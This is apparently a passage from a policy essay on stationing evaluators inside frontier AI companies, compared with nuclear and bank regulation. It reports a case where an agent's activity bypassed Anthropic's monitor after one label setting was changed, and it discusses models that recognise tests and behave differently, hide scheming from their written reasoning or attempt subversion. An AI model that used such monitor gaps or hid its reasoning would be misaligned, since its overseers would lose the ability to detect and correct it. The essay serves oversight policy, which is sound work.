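But companies also give models a lot of freedom in ordinary work, using them to run experiments and to train, test and monitor other models. Anthropic keeps only some of its internal agents in isolated environments. Apollo Research worries that a model in this position could start running without permission on the company's computers or tamper with the training of its successor, though it doesn't claim that either has happened.

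The claim is therefore well supported for break-ins and more speculative for the worst scenarios. It supports overseeing how a company trains and uses its models, but the government could do that with a hold point before internal use, without stationing staff in the company's office.

### 2. Reports and scheduled tests can miss it

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model is not enough. Some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before the final version exists. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model is running. The model may also recognise that it is taking a test.

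Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive AI model that can tell a test from real use could look harmless to evaluators and behave differently afterwards. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because a backup generator starts or fails to start in the same way whether or not anybody is watching.

There is some evidence for this. Charnock and colleagues report that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during training. But mentioning a test is not the same as cheating on it, and o3 dates from 2025. More worryingly, Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model it called "Hacker-Opus", although the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

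Testing only the final version can also miss useful evidence. Signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goal while appearing to follow instructions, can increase during training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning. An evaluator who sees only the final version can't tell whether the model stopped scheming or learned not to write it down.

Apollo earns money from embedded evaluations, so it benefits if people accept this argument. But government testers have run into limits too. Transformer reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly check whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, although OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that they did. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that Apollo, METR and the US government's CAISI all lack the time and model access they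 need for rigorous testing.

Improving the tests would help, but it would not reveal whether a company had switched on its monitors, which OpenAI had not done before the Hugging Face break-in. A company can let evaluators try versions of a model saved during training, over the same kind of connection its customers use, without delaying the release. Evaluators could even write the tests and let the company run them. Such testing would make it much easier to see scheming appear and disappear.

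If the company knows the date of a review, it can tidy up beforehand. If it decides when to invite evaluators, it may invite them when it expects a good result. Reviews can instead follow a particular event, such as a large jump in a model's abilities, but then the company has to tell the evaluators that the event has happened.

Surprise visits would avoid some of this. Food and drug inspectors already use them, and an AI company could vet the visitors and prepare their computers in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that can withstand deception, so a government has options between a single test and a permanent team.

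Apollo makes a strong argument against relying on final tests, and it also supports giving outsiders access throughout development. It is a weaker argument for permanent staff, because frequent testing and a few surprise visits might catch most of the same problems.

### 3. Someone there continuously would notice in time

Much of the work at an AI company is digital, and AI agents do a growing share of it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 15 working weeks to read them. The METR and Redwood investigators had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

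With the company's logs and good software for searching them, a government team could work remotely, as British bank supervisors mostly do. Working in the company's office would not help the team read the logs faster. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe technical safeguards that could protect both the evaluators and the company's data during remote evaluations.

The best reply comes from a small trial at Anthropic in March 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. One METR employee spent three weeks there trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. The monitor covered only activity that other software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The employee could change that label with a single setting, and the agent's activity then bypassed the monitor. The monitor also missed some "subagents", which are helpers that an agent starts to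 do part of its task.

METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Someone reading the monitor's reports from a government office would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the missing activity would not have appeared in them.

Evaluators also learn by asking questions. Engineers who build a safety system may know that one part often fails but never have written this down, because everyone on their team knows it. During the six days at OpenAI, originally planned as two, METR and Redwood asked how the company had assembled the data they were analysing, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts.

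An evaluator could ask many of the same questions on a video call. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, with the access of a remote employee, and they consider deeper access the main benefit of embedding. Their better argument for working on site is security. If evaluators log in over the internet, an attacker who steals their passwords might be able to copy a model or remove its safeguards. Using the company's computers in its building lets evaluators see more without taking anything off site.

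But people may also say less when an evaluator is in the room, or move the conversation to a channel that the evaluator can't read. Even an evaluator who is free to join any meeting may miss important discussions if staff start having them informally, such as over lunch.

Noticing "in time" is harder still. The trial at Anthropic found the flaws before they had caused any known harm, which is what advocates hope for. But embedded evaluators can't stop an attack that starts after they've gone home, whereas monitoring software can run all night. They are therefore probably more useful for checking that software than for watching for attacks themselves. They can find out what it misses, and whether anyone acts when it raises an alarm.

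The trial lasted only three weeks, so it doesn't show what a permanent team would add. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment because AI companies change their systems so often that findings quickly go out of date. This is plausible, since a software update could easily reopen a gap that METR had found. But the evidence for permanent teams still comes mostly from other industries, and even there, the NRC's resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the rust but didn't understand its significance.

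Expertise matters at AI companies too. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The best-supported combination is a continuous supply of logs and a few experts who can question anyone. The experts would need desks at the developer mainly for the most sensitive material.

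### 4. Governments could afford it

The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so the number of staff needed looks manageable. The table applies three staffing levels to those five companies.

| | Sites or companies | People at each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC residents at power plants | 54 | At least 2 | At least 108 |
| Federal Reserve teams at the largest bank holding companies, 2014 | 8 | 15 to 20 | 120 to 160 |
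| AI developers, at the NRC's minimum | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| AI developers, with teams the size of METR's at Anthropic | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| AI developers, at the Federal Reserve's level | 5 | 15 to 20 | 75 to 100 |

Suppose each person costs $1 million a year, including computing. The largest version would then cost $100 million a year, or $20 million per company, which the government could recover through fees as the NRC does. In *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, mentions data centres that cost $100 billion each. Each company's yearly fee would be 0.02% of the cost of one such data centre.

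Staff would be much harder to find than money. Few organisations can do this work, and Charnock and colleagues expect that some would have to take staff away from research and from testing models before release. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to check even Anthropic alone.

The NRC's minimum of two residents is also misleading on its own, because residents can call on specialists from a regional office, though vacancies there can limit this help. Two evaluators at OpenAI without such support would be in a much weaker position.

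The number of developers could grow as it becomes cheaper to reproduce what the leading companies can do. Placing teams the size of the Federal Reserve's at 30 developers would take 450 to 600 people. A government would then probably have to reserve close oversight for the largest companies and rely on lighter checks for the rest.

There are few companies to cover, but nobody has shown how many evaluators it takes to understand one, so any figure is a guess. Staffing levels at banks and power plants may not carry over to AI companies. Apollo Research points out that a developer will always know more than outsiders about its own training runs, but outsiders can pool specialist knowledge and use it at several companies. That favours a small team at each developer, backed by a shared group of experts, much like the NRC's resident inspectors and regional specialists.

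### 5. Closeness need not cost independence

An evaluator can lose independence by wanting something from the company, such as a job or another contract, or by coming to see things as its staff do. Both are likely in AI, where few people have the right skills and many of them know one another. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied.

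Nuclear and bank regulators have several remedies, which Wills suggests using for AI. One is rotation, in which supervisors move to a different company at least every five years. Rotation would help less in AI than in nuclear power, because an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI may keep the same flat and friends, while an NRC inspector who moves from Ohio to Georgia leaves the neighbours behind. The evaluator would also have to learn the new company's systems from the beginning.

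Cooling-off periods deal with job offers. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule would remove much of the temptation in Bak-Coleman's example, in which an evaluator receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation. If the rule also covered the company's competitors, it would help to protect trade secrets. But it would also make evaluators harder to recruit, because an AI company is often the obvious next employer for someone with an evaluator's skills.

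Reviews across several companies look more promising. One team examines the same subject at every company, so a lenient assessment of one stands out beside the others. METR has tried something similar by sending a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that they varied in how thoroughly they tracked internal use of computing power. An evaluator who knew only the laxest of the four might have thought its practice was normal.

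None of these remedies helps if the evaluator needs the company's permission to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic redact or veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring, but under such terms the public can read only the reviews that a company chooses not to veto. METR expected different terms for its later work at Anthropic.

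Working closely with a company carries a risk of capture, which nuclear and bank regulators have learned to live with but have not shown they can remove. An advocate could fairly answer that a slightly too friendly evaluator is better than none. Gyges disagrees, and thinks that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. A weak evaluator could indeed be worse than none if legislators relaxed because METR had staff at Anthropic. The remedies for capture therefore matter most when an evaluator has a legal right to be inside the company and other evaluators examine the same company.

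### 6. The evaluator should be a government official

Leicht gives four reasons for using private organisations instead:

- The US government lacks people who can do the work.
- Several officials and departments want to run AI policy, and expertise built up in one of them could go to waste if another wins.
- Private evaluators already get on with the companies' safety teams, whereas conversations would stop if a group from the National Security Agency sat down at the table.
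- Private evaluators would be less intrusive than officials, whom the Chinese Communist Party places inside private companies.

Ball agrees about expertise, arguing that good evaluators will expect salaries far above government pay scales and quick access to large amounts of computing power. He also says the administration hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, then fired him within days. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though he presented the proposal as his own. His description of CAISI fits other accounts of its troubles.

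These problems are specific to the US government today, however. Transformer credits Britain's AI Security Institute with "immense technical expertise", so a government can hire good people if it tries. Congress could raise the pay of American evaluators, and it could end the competition between departments by giving the job to one of them. Until it does, there is a sensible case for building up expertise outside government, where any department can use it.

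Leicht's point about good relationships is more awkward, because those relationships also make capture likely. He accepts this and concludes that the government would have to oversee the private evaluators. The government would then still need some experts of its own, though probably fewer.

The main argument against private evaluators is that a company can get rid of them. Gyges complains that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a company stop an evaluation before anyone publishes the findings. They recognise that this would hide bad results, but think it might persuade more companies to take part. Few people would say a nuclear plant was under oversight if it could send its resident inspector away before a critical report came out.

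This objection is much stronger against an evaluator the company invites than against private evaluators in general. Leicht wants the government to insist on access, although a phone call from the White House is a weak way to insist. Illinois has gone further and requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its law. Those developers can still look for an auditor they like.

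Ball's plan has a similar weakness. He wants the government to license private auditors, and perhaps to give some protection from lawsuits to companies that pass an audit. If a company can choose among the licensed auditors, it has a good reason to choose the most lenient, and the public might then find it harder to sue the company. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

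A public agency could avoid this by assigning an evaluator to each company and keeping the sole right to end the assignment. The evaluator could then earn a private salary but still have much of an official's independence. The company could object to a particular person for good reason. In international nuclear inspections, countries must similarly consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.

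Only a government can grant the legal power to enter a company or stop a training run. But the person stationed inside the company does not need to hold that power, as the NRC's resident inspectors show. A private evaluator with a legal duty to report serious findings to an agency with those powers would be in a similar position, as long as someone at the agency understood the report.

Trade secrets matter less to the choice between officials and private evaluators than companies might expect. Both can leave for a competitor, and cooling-off periods can cover both. Officials may have a small advantage because American nuclear and drug regulators already have rules for keeping commercial secrets out of public documents. Private evaluators' records can end up in court, as when a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

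The security of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of it, depends more on where evaluators examine them than on who employs the evaluators.

The risk of political misuse is the most serious argument against using officials. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to favour a particular person or group without telling its users. The American agencies that could look for this all belong to the executive branch, which also awards AI contracts, controls exports of the chips AI companies need, and can bring competition cases against those companies. If a president wanted AI models to favour the White House, the government's testers would have little reason to check for this, and companies might comply without being asked.

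They do not show that this has happened with AI. Their closest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over misinformation. An appeals court found that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Even so, an official who reports to the White House and can read a company's internal messages would be unusually well placed to apply pressure. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to have its own technical team to test the models that government uses. A similar team could receive embedded evaluators' reports, so that the White House would not be the only part of government to see them.

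Private evaluators have political problems too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Leicht's plan would also let the White House decide when to act on the evaluators' findings, so it protects companies' privacy better than it protects them from a president who holds a grudge against them.

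The evidence therefore supports government control over which evaluators get access and what happens after a bad finding more than it supports having the government employ the evaluators. In the United States today, private experts look like the better choice, provided that an agency assigns them and only the agency can remove them. Britain has a stronger case for sending officials because its institute already has the expertise. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and British officials have no obvious right to work in their San Francisco offices.

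## Whether on-site inspectors need detailed rules to inspect against

A government that wants to control what happens after a bad finding must also decide what counts as one. NRC resident inspectors compare a plant with its licensing basis, the rules and commitments it must follow, and a finding means the company fell short. The NRC then grades many findings by their effect on core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage the fuel. AI companies have no comparable body of rules, and there is no agreed way to calculate how much a mistake adds to the risk.

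Suppose an evaluator learns that a model wrote 300 times in one day that its task might be a test. This could be an early sign of deception, or the tasks could have looked artificial. Because there is no rule on how many such remarks are too many, the evaluator can't say whether the company did anything wrong.

Evaluators would have the same difficulty with a company's decisions. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that developers record how they respond to warning signs during training and share the record with outside reviewers. For example, a developer that notices alarming reasoning might train the model on nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it repeatedly could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training is acceptable, so a reviewer could understand every entry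 in the record and still have no basis for a finding.

Even a passed test can be hard to interpret. A model's failure to help testers plan an attack is reassuring only if the testers thought of the right dangers, chose realistic tasks and got the model to perform at its best. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and justify such assumptions, many of which nobody can currently justify well. The NRC's cooling rule also depends on a company's assumptions, but engineers can check many of those against experiments.

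A government could write minimum rules before it sends in inspectors, inspect each company against the company's own commitments, or rely on its inspectors' judgment.

### Writing the rules first

ARI's plan for federal examiners comes closest to starting with rules. ARI wants minimum standards for each developer's safety framework, which is its published plan for managing severe risks. The framework would cover five areas, including hacking and loss of control. For each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests for danger, why those tests are good enough, what result would force it to act, and when it would notify the government. Examinations would start at the outset, without waiting for a finished rulebook, and the regulator would update the standards periodically.

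Public standards are useful mainly because they stop a company from passing a test that only it has seen. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, raises this problem with OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to halt development if it judges a model's hacking abilities to be "critical". OpenAI can resume once it has specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard", but according to the post it has never published that standard. It could therefore follow its process perfectly without outsiders learning whether the safeguards were any good.

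According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed a pause at the company and argued that a developer should have enough time to meet a safety bar, rather than wait for a fixed period. That is sensible, but somebody has to set the bar.

A badly chosen rule could do harm. If a regulator limited how often a model may remark that it is being tested, companies could comply by training models not to mention it. Evaluators would lose a useful warning sign, and the models might be just as good at recognising tests as before.

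Rules about what the company does are easier to write. Without first working out how dangerous each model is, a government could require companies to keep their monitors on, save their agents' logs and isolate training from the internet. An inspector could check the isolation rule on the first day. OpenAI already trains models in environments without internet access and automatically stops the work if its monitors detect that a model has got online, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

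### Inspecting companies against their own commitments

ONR takes a different approach. It requires "adequate arrangements", lets the company write them, and inspects the company against what it wrote.

AI companies already publish something similar in their safety frameworks, which laws in California, New York and Illinois require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is written to cover the models that California's law and the EU's AI Act regulate. An inspector could start with these documents now.

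Many of the commitments are worded so loosely that an inspector would struggle to show that a company had broken them. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible". If a company skipped an outside evaluation, an inspector would have to show that one was appropriate or feasible under wording the company itself wrote. OpenAI's governance framework also covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An inspector might therefore find a serious problem with an internal model that the framework doesn't cover.

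British licence conditions are vague too, but ONR decides what "adequate" means and can stop a company from changing its arrangements unilaterally. ARI objects that AI developers can currently revise their safety commitments whenever they like.

Evaluators' own recommendations could lead developers to make firmer commitments. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, how, and how much progress they have made. The next evaluator would then have specific commitments to check.

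### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case would give inspectors more to work with than a general framework, because the company has to argue that a particular activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour.

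The guidelines have some surprisingly British features. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains that the documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

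OpenAI's vetoes are close to a hold point, except that everyone who has one works for the company, whereas ONR can refuse permission even after all of a company's own reviewers have agreed. OpenAI's guidelines also call for the board's Safety and Security Committee to see the documents and for auditors to have enough access to check them. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice.

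### Testing a company's safety claims

Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to do much of what ONR's specialists do with a safety case. Under its September proposal, a developer would make specific safety claims and the evaluators would try to verify or falsify them. The evaluators would not need a rule on how many suspicious remarks a model may make, because they could check whether the remarks contradict the developer's claims.

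Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently before it continues. They all concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the developer's control over it or its successors:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
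3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect any reasoning about it.

Each claim needs different evidence. Evaluators could test the fourth by planting examples of subversive reasoning in the logs and counting how many the monitors catch. One confirmed attempt would disprove the third, but no number of clean logs could prove it, especially if the monitors have gaps. The second depends on what counts as a strong test, so evaluators still have to use judgment.

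Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines four areas that match these claims. As in British regulation, the company makes the argument and outsiders look for flaws. Apollo specifies the claims, so a company can't choose four easy ones. But a company could satisfy all four and still release a model that helps a customer build a weapon, so a full inspection would need more claims.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to requiring companies to convince outside auditors with a safety case before they can proceed. He argues that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, even in theory. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could proceed dangerously with "a stamp of approval". Westover also compares such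 a system to a driver who plans to brake at the edge of a cliff, because he thinks it might stop companies too late.

This is a strong argument against treating an accepted safety case as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker one against using a safety case to guide inspections. If an evaluator shows that a company's monitors miss half of the planted examples, the company has learned something important, even if nobody knows what catch rate would be high enough. ONR can grant permission based on a safety case partly because engineers understand reactors well. Without a similar understanding of AI models, an AI regulator might have to use safety cases mainly to find reasons to stop a developer from proceeding.

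### Relying on inspectors' judgment

Bank examiners rely heavily on their own judgment, and advocates of AI supervision think this approach suits a young field. Banking and nuclear power both have agreed-upon measures of risk. Banks use value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose over a short period, and nuclear plants use core damage frequency. AI has no equivalent, so these advocates prefer giving officials wide discretion to writing rules that may turn out to be based on the wrong measures.

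Discretion would help an official decide where to look. An official who reads that a model keeps mentioning tests could ask for more transcripts, interview the training team and find out whether earlier versions did the same, without having to accuse anyone of a violation. ARI would also require examiners to report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the developer's framework covers.

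Punishing a company because an official is uneasy is much harder to justify. The NRC had decades of experience with reactors, yet it replaced its old system for grading plants partly because people found that system subjective and inconsistent. An AI official would have less experience, and the company would have more experts and probably more lawyers. Inspectors can use judgment to choose their questions, but a decision to stop an expensive training run needs a reason that the company, and perhaps a court, can examine.

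### A hypothetical case: the monitor that was off for two days

Imagine that an official based at an AI company learns on Monday that the software monitoring a training run was off all weekend. The training team had switched it off to free up computing power, a believable motive given that The Next Web puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at 20%. The monitor is now back on. The company saved the agents' logs from the weekend, but nobody has checked them.

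Suppose a detailed law requires the company to monitor models whenever they use tools during training. If monitoring stops for more than an hour, the law also requires the company to pause the run and check the logs from the unmonitored period before continuing. The official then only has to establish that the monitor was off for 48 hours. The company should have paused the run on Saturday and must do so now, whatever its reasons and whether or not any agent misbehaved. The official reports the violation to the agency, which decides on the penalty.

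The agency would still have no equivalent of core damage frequency to help it choose between a warning and a large fine. The rule would also be less useful if the monitor was on but missed part of the agents' activity, as METR found with a monitor at Anthropic, because the company would have complied without knowing everything its agents were doing.

**Under goals and a hold point.** Suppose instead that a British-style regulator let the run begin after reading the company's safety case, which relied partly on the monitor to catch any agent trying to escape. For two days, that part of the safety case was false. The company replies that the agents had no internet access, so another safeguard protected the public. The regulator's specialists have to decide whether that safeguard was enough, and will probably want to see the logs first. They could order a halt that day, or let the run continue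 and refuse permission at the next hold point, which might come before staff start using the model.

The company would also have to justify switching the monitor off. If monitoring costs $200,000 a day, the company saved $400,000 by switching it off for two days. Under the British test, it would have to show that spending that money on monitoring would have been grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It would probably struggle, because it bears the burden of proof and nobody can estimate that risk well.

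**Under today's voluntary arrangements,** an outside evaluator, not an official, would have to discover the problem. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. But a monitor that is off sends no alerts, so the company would need a separate check that the monitor is working. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs when a new problem might invalidate the safety case. OpenAI's staff would decide whether a weekend without monitoring counts.

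日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can halt a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its systems flagging a concern, and expects teams to pause the activity if a model has probably crossed an important security boundary. An evaluator who disagreed with a decision to continue a training run could complain to the board's committee and eventually publish a report, but the run might have finished by then.

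| | Who decides? | On what standard? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | The law requires the pause, and the agency chooses the penalty | Whether monitoring stopped for more than an hour | The pause is immediate, and the penalty takes longer |
| Goals and a hold point | The regulator | Whether the safety case still holds and the company did all that was reasonably practicable | A halt could come the same day, but a full assessment could take weeks or months |
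| Voluntary arrangements | The company | Its own guidelines and safety case | Within a minute of a decision to stop, but nobody outside can require that decision |

The detailed rule works best here because the failure is simple. Software could detect within minutes that a monitor was off, long before an official heard about it on Monday. The official would be more useful for finding out why the team thought it could switch off the monitor, whether anyone objected, and whether it had happened before.

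### Combining British goals with American residents

A government could borrow the goals and hold points from Britain and the resident inspectors from the United States. The law would require a developer to keep its models under control so far as reasonably practicable. The developer would write its own detailed arrangements and a safety case for each major training run. Officials working inside the company would check whether its staff followed them.

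ONR's inspectors depend heavily on the safety case between visits. A resident inspector could notice that engineers ignore a company's excellent monitoring policy at weekends. The American system would gain flexibility in return. A developer could replace its monitoring software without waiting for the government to amend a rule, as long as it updated the safety case and the new software worked at least as well. The regulator could also use what the residents learned when making its decision at the next hold point.

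Voluntary arrangements can't provide all of this. A law would need to:

- place the safety duty on the developer and cover training and internal deployment;
- let the regulator reject weak arrangements and stop the developer from changing approved ones alone;
- give residents access without an invitation, for which Charnock and colleagues cite the NRC's access rule, 10 CFR 50.70, as one precedent;
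- protect employees who talk to residents;
- create the hold points, and let the regulator halt a run between them.

Existing state laws provide only parts of this. In Illinois, an auditor comes once a year rather than being resident on site. Amodei's November principles go further, and the first requires risk assessment, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

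The most serious objection is that a developer could set itself easy commitments. Suppose one company promises to monitor every training run, and another promises to monitor only those it considers high-risk. Both switch off their monitors for a weekend during a training run. The first company has broken its promise, while the second can say that its run was low-risk. If resident inspectors checked only whether companies kept their promises, the more careful company would get the bad report and have a reason to promise less the next year.

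ONR guards against this by comparing a company's arrangements with good practice elsewhere. An AI regulator could similarly ask the second company why it can't monitor every run when its competitor does. This comparison doesn't require an exact measure of risk, but it fails if every company's practice is poor. ARI therefore wants the regulator to use its own judgment rather than defer to industry practice, and to raise the minimum when a developer shows that something better is feasible.

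A few fixed rules would also help. If the law required developers to monitor all training runs in which models use tools, neither company could promise less. Their other arrangements could still differ, and resident inspectors could concentrate on whether the monitors work.

ARI also wants a guarantee that no new set of standards will leave the public with a lower margin of safety than the last. The regulator could still relax a technical requirement, but until someone develops a good measure of AI risk, it would struggle to prove that the public would stay at least as safe. A mistaken rule could therefore be very hard to remove.
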